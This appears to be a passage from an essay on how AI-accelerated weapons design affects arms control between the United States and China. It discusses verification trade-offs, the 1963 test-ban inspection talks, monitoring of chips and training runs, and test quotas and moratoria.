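| Interceptors in orbit | Gives up tests that industry plans for 2028 | Its missiles face a weaker defence |

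For the United States, AI strengthens the case for the nuclear test ban unless it helps China make up for having run far fewer nuclear tests. American officials have more reason to refuse limits on testing hypersonic missiles, because they are paying for many more test flights and may expect AI to help them overtake China.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) says that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. Faster American design gives China a reason to reconsider, because a flight-test quota would limit how many designs an American laboratory could test, even if it had finished dozens. But Chinese officials could also see a trap of the kind India described in 1996, in which American laboratories spend the years of a test ban improving their simulations.

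China's main advantage is in production. Péczeli points out that Russia and China have shown they can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States struggles to maintain its own but leads in making the advanced chips that AI needs. A limit on tests alone would restrict the side that is better at designing new weapons and leave the other free to build more of the weapons it already has. Washington would therefore probably also want a limit on the number of weapons, and Beijing would want something in return, such as limits on interceptors in orbit.

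### What monitoring gives away

Two states that would both gain from a limit may still fail to agree on how to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the deal.

Their condition for a state to resist cheating, leaving out the discount for future gains, is

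[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance, which the cheater loses if caught or if the finished weapon becomes known. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If λ is 10 per cent, monitors need at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the work. If AI doubles λ to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, they need at least a 63 per cent chance. Faster development therefore requires closer monitoring, which usually exposes more secrets.

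Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show why even a state with no active weapons programme to hide may obstruct inspectors. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. But the office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while helping his opponents. Inspectors who learned enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this inference contributed to the 2003 invasion.

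States can avoid the need for inspections by limiting only what they can observe from outside. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. A ban on large nuclear explosions or long missile flights would also limit something states can observe from outside.

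Negotiators can also design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting INF Treaty inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept this at its own plants. The two sides settled for the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna, who could check what left a factory without seeing the assembly line. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections to inspection protected incompetence more than military strength.

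### Tests and designs

How much access inspectors need, and how much unrelated information they learn, depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use and by integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when military use is hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

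| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements possible with little or no inspection, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements possible with close inspection, as with nuclear fuel plants | Worst prospects, as with drones and cyber weapons |

A technology can move from one category to another. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The United States wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s most missiles were in silos and space rockets had become visibly different, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress the change in the rockets. Both probably helped,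 but the change in the rockets matters more for new weapons, because governments could agree to test them at separate sites or in ways that make them easy to recognise.

The same two variables help explain why states find it easier to monitor tests than design. A long missile flight is easy to recognise, and monitoring it reveals little about the rest of the economy. Observers at a hypersonic test range would see more, but the host could move other equipment out of sight. Weapons design is hard to distinguish from other engineering because engineers use similar software for spacecraft and warheads. It is also integrated with other secret work, which uses the same computers and staff. An inspector who read enough files to be sure that nobody was designing a forbidden weapon would also learn how to build the permitted ones.

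Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated into both military and civilian life, which they think will make limits on it unverifiable. They base this forecast on older technologies, and they acknowledge that politics also affects whether states agree. The record of those technologies still gives little encouragement, because the only agreement to emerge among those with both traits was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

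### Monitoring chips and data centres

Some researchers hope to monitor AI itself through the chips and data centres it needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would go further. It would cap the computation used to train a model, place all but small clusters of AI chips under monitoring, and restrict research into more efficient training.

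Daley examines a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and could ask for access if something did not match. Daley wants the monitors to collect only what they need, and the inspected state to be able to check what they collect. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a determined government.

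Even if monitoring of training runs worked, it would not reveal what weapons a state was designing, because weapons engineers mostly need to use AI models rather than train them. The Aires Tide team connected a model to simulation programs it already had, which may not have required a training run large enough to declare. Records of chip use show how much computing took place, but a calculation of heat flow around a warhead looks much like one for a spacecraft returning to Earth. To tell them apart, monitors would have to examine the work itself on machines such as El Capitan, where Livermore does its most secret work.

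Limits on training could still slow weapons design by delaying better models. But states would keep the models they already had, and Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without further training if people use more computing power when they run it. Monitoring chips could therefore supplement a limit on weapons tests but could not replace one.

### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments do not settle how much monitoring is enough. In the test-ban talks that ended in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained for three years over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. These were the main offers:

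| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly about 30 over several years, or just over 4 a year | 2–3, perhaps to be withdrawn |
| July 1963 | A partial ban without inspections | None |

Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* gives the figures for 1960 and February 1963, and Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reports a compromise in April. A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side thought he had offered two to four inspections. Khrushchev announced that he accepted. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only numbers Dean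 had mentioned were eight to ten.

The technical evidence did not favour any of these numbers. In February 1963 William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain as many as half, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). That would leave about 25. If the Soviet Union conducted one secret test in a year, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, they would have a 12 per cent chance of catching it with three visits and 28 per cent with seven. If it conducted six, the chance of catching at least one would be 58 per cent with three visits and 90 per cent with seven.

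Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but someone still had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Foster thought six would be enough, although American policy at the time was ten. His staff believed that the Soviet Union could hide one small test or perhaps a few, but not a useful series. The CIA's director, John McCone, who wrote the memorandum, was more worried. He feared that only the United States would stop improving its weapons. He also noted that nobody would be inspecting laboratories for preparations for a future test series, a problem that more visits to the sites of suspicious tremors could not have solved.

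Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of American debates over test bans, explains why such disputes last. As Daley summarises her argument, instruments limit what monitors can detect, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made it easiest to muffle an explosion in a cavern, while supporters stressed how hard this would be and the consequences of being caught.

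Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters less. In their view, legislators reject monitoring as too weak only because fear of spying has kept it weak. Khrushchev did have a weakness to hide, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". But secrecy does not easily explain why he could accept three visits and not seven. Kennedy offered to let the Soviet Union take security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, so four more visits would have revealed little more. Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six, but he needed the votes of senators who wanted strict inspection. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

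Daley expects AI to make this kind of dispute worse. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, so critics abroad will demand more access. Better AI analysis helps monitors find violations, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same records, including records they collected years earlier. A state might therefore refuse to share telemetry or seismic data it would have considered harmless in 1990.

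### Limit development, use or neither?

Supporters of preventive arms control want governments to act before a dangerous weapon enters service. Jürgen Altmann, who has developed the idea since the 1990s, recommends that governments assess early whether a new military technology would violate humanitarian law, make war more likely or harm civilian society. If it would, he recommends banning it at the development or testing stage, with exceptions for useful civilian work and a way for inspectors to verify compliance. No army depends on the weapon at that stage, which is an advantage, but governments must give it up before they know how useful it would be. A state that expects to lead in the technology has the least reason to agree.

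Péczeli, by contrast, prefers limits on use. She suggests, for example, that states promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems, or to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from another state's early-warning satellites. Governments could agree on such rules quickly and without laboratory inspections, but the rules would not slow a build-up. A promise not to attack a computer network is also hard to verify, and Péczeli relies on the threat of retaliation in kind to enforce it. Vaynman and Volpe also consider limits on behaviour more promising, though they warn that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

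Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such limits most strongly, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then help with a cyber attack. They think China supports international limits because it is behind in AI models and chips and intends to cheat. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools and expertise. They think the American advantage in these areas could last five to ten years.

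Their argument about general-purpose technology is strong against limits on AI itself but weak against limits on weapons tests, because missile tests, unlike AI, don't serve everyday civilian purposes. Their complaint about cheating applies to both kinds of limit. They say past treaties kept the United States from learning about weapons while violators went on learning, which is also the main American objection to the nuclear test ban. Their alternative is also open to cheating, since they describe Chinese organisations getting restricted chips through middlemen and cloud services. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, which contains the case against verification.

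### Terms for fast programmes

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* finds that no recent event has had a comparable effect on Washington, Beijing and Moscow. The three governments are therefore more likely to begin with terms that require them to give up little.

Advance notice of tests is the least demanding limit. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi warn that China's new early-warning system could mistake an American missile test for an attack, so both countries would be safer if they announced their launches to each other. Such notice does not slow anyone down, but a much longer notice period could. Péczeli describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the American nuclear weapons agency, for the United States and Russia to exchange ten-year plans for deploying missile-defence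 interceptors, update the plans every year and give perhaps three years' notice of any change. AI might let engineers design and test a weapon faster than that, in which case the notice period would delay its deployment.

Quotas slow testing directly, but negotiators would need to revise them if AI cuts the number of test flights a missile needs. If that number fell from 20 to six, they would have to lower a quota of six flights a year to fewer than two for testing to take as long as before. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for its first review ten years after it enters into force, which would be far too late for such a revision. An annual review would suit a quota better, but it would give each government a chance every year to demand better terms. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start that the quota will fall each year unless both sides decide otherwise.

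Reciprocal moratoria, in which each state refrains from a kind of test for as long as the other does, need no ratification and can begin within days. A quick start matters because delay encourages states to rush through tests before the moratorium begins. CNA notes that the pause in nuclear testing Moscow proposed in March 1958 took effect only after seven months and many hurried tests. But moratoria are easy to abandon, so they work best where neither side has much to gain by testing.

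Péczeli suggests starting with weapons a state has already decided not to build. The United States, for instance, does not plan to deploy a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a warhead part way round the Earth in orbit so that it can approach from an unexpected direction. China flew a glider this way in 2021, according to the Pentagon. The United States would lose nothing from a mutual pause in such flights, but China would lose a weapon it may still want, so Beijing would probably ask in return for a pause in testing interceptors in orbit.
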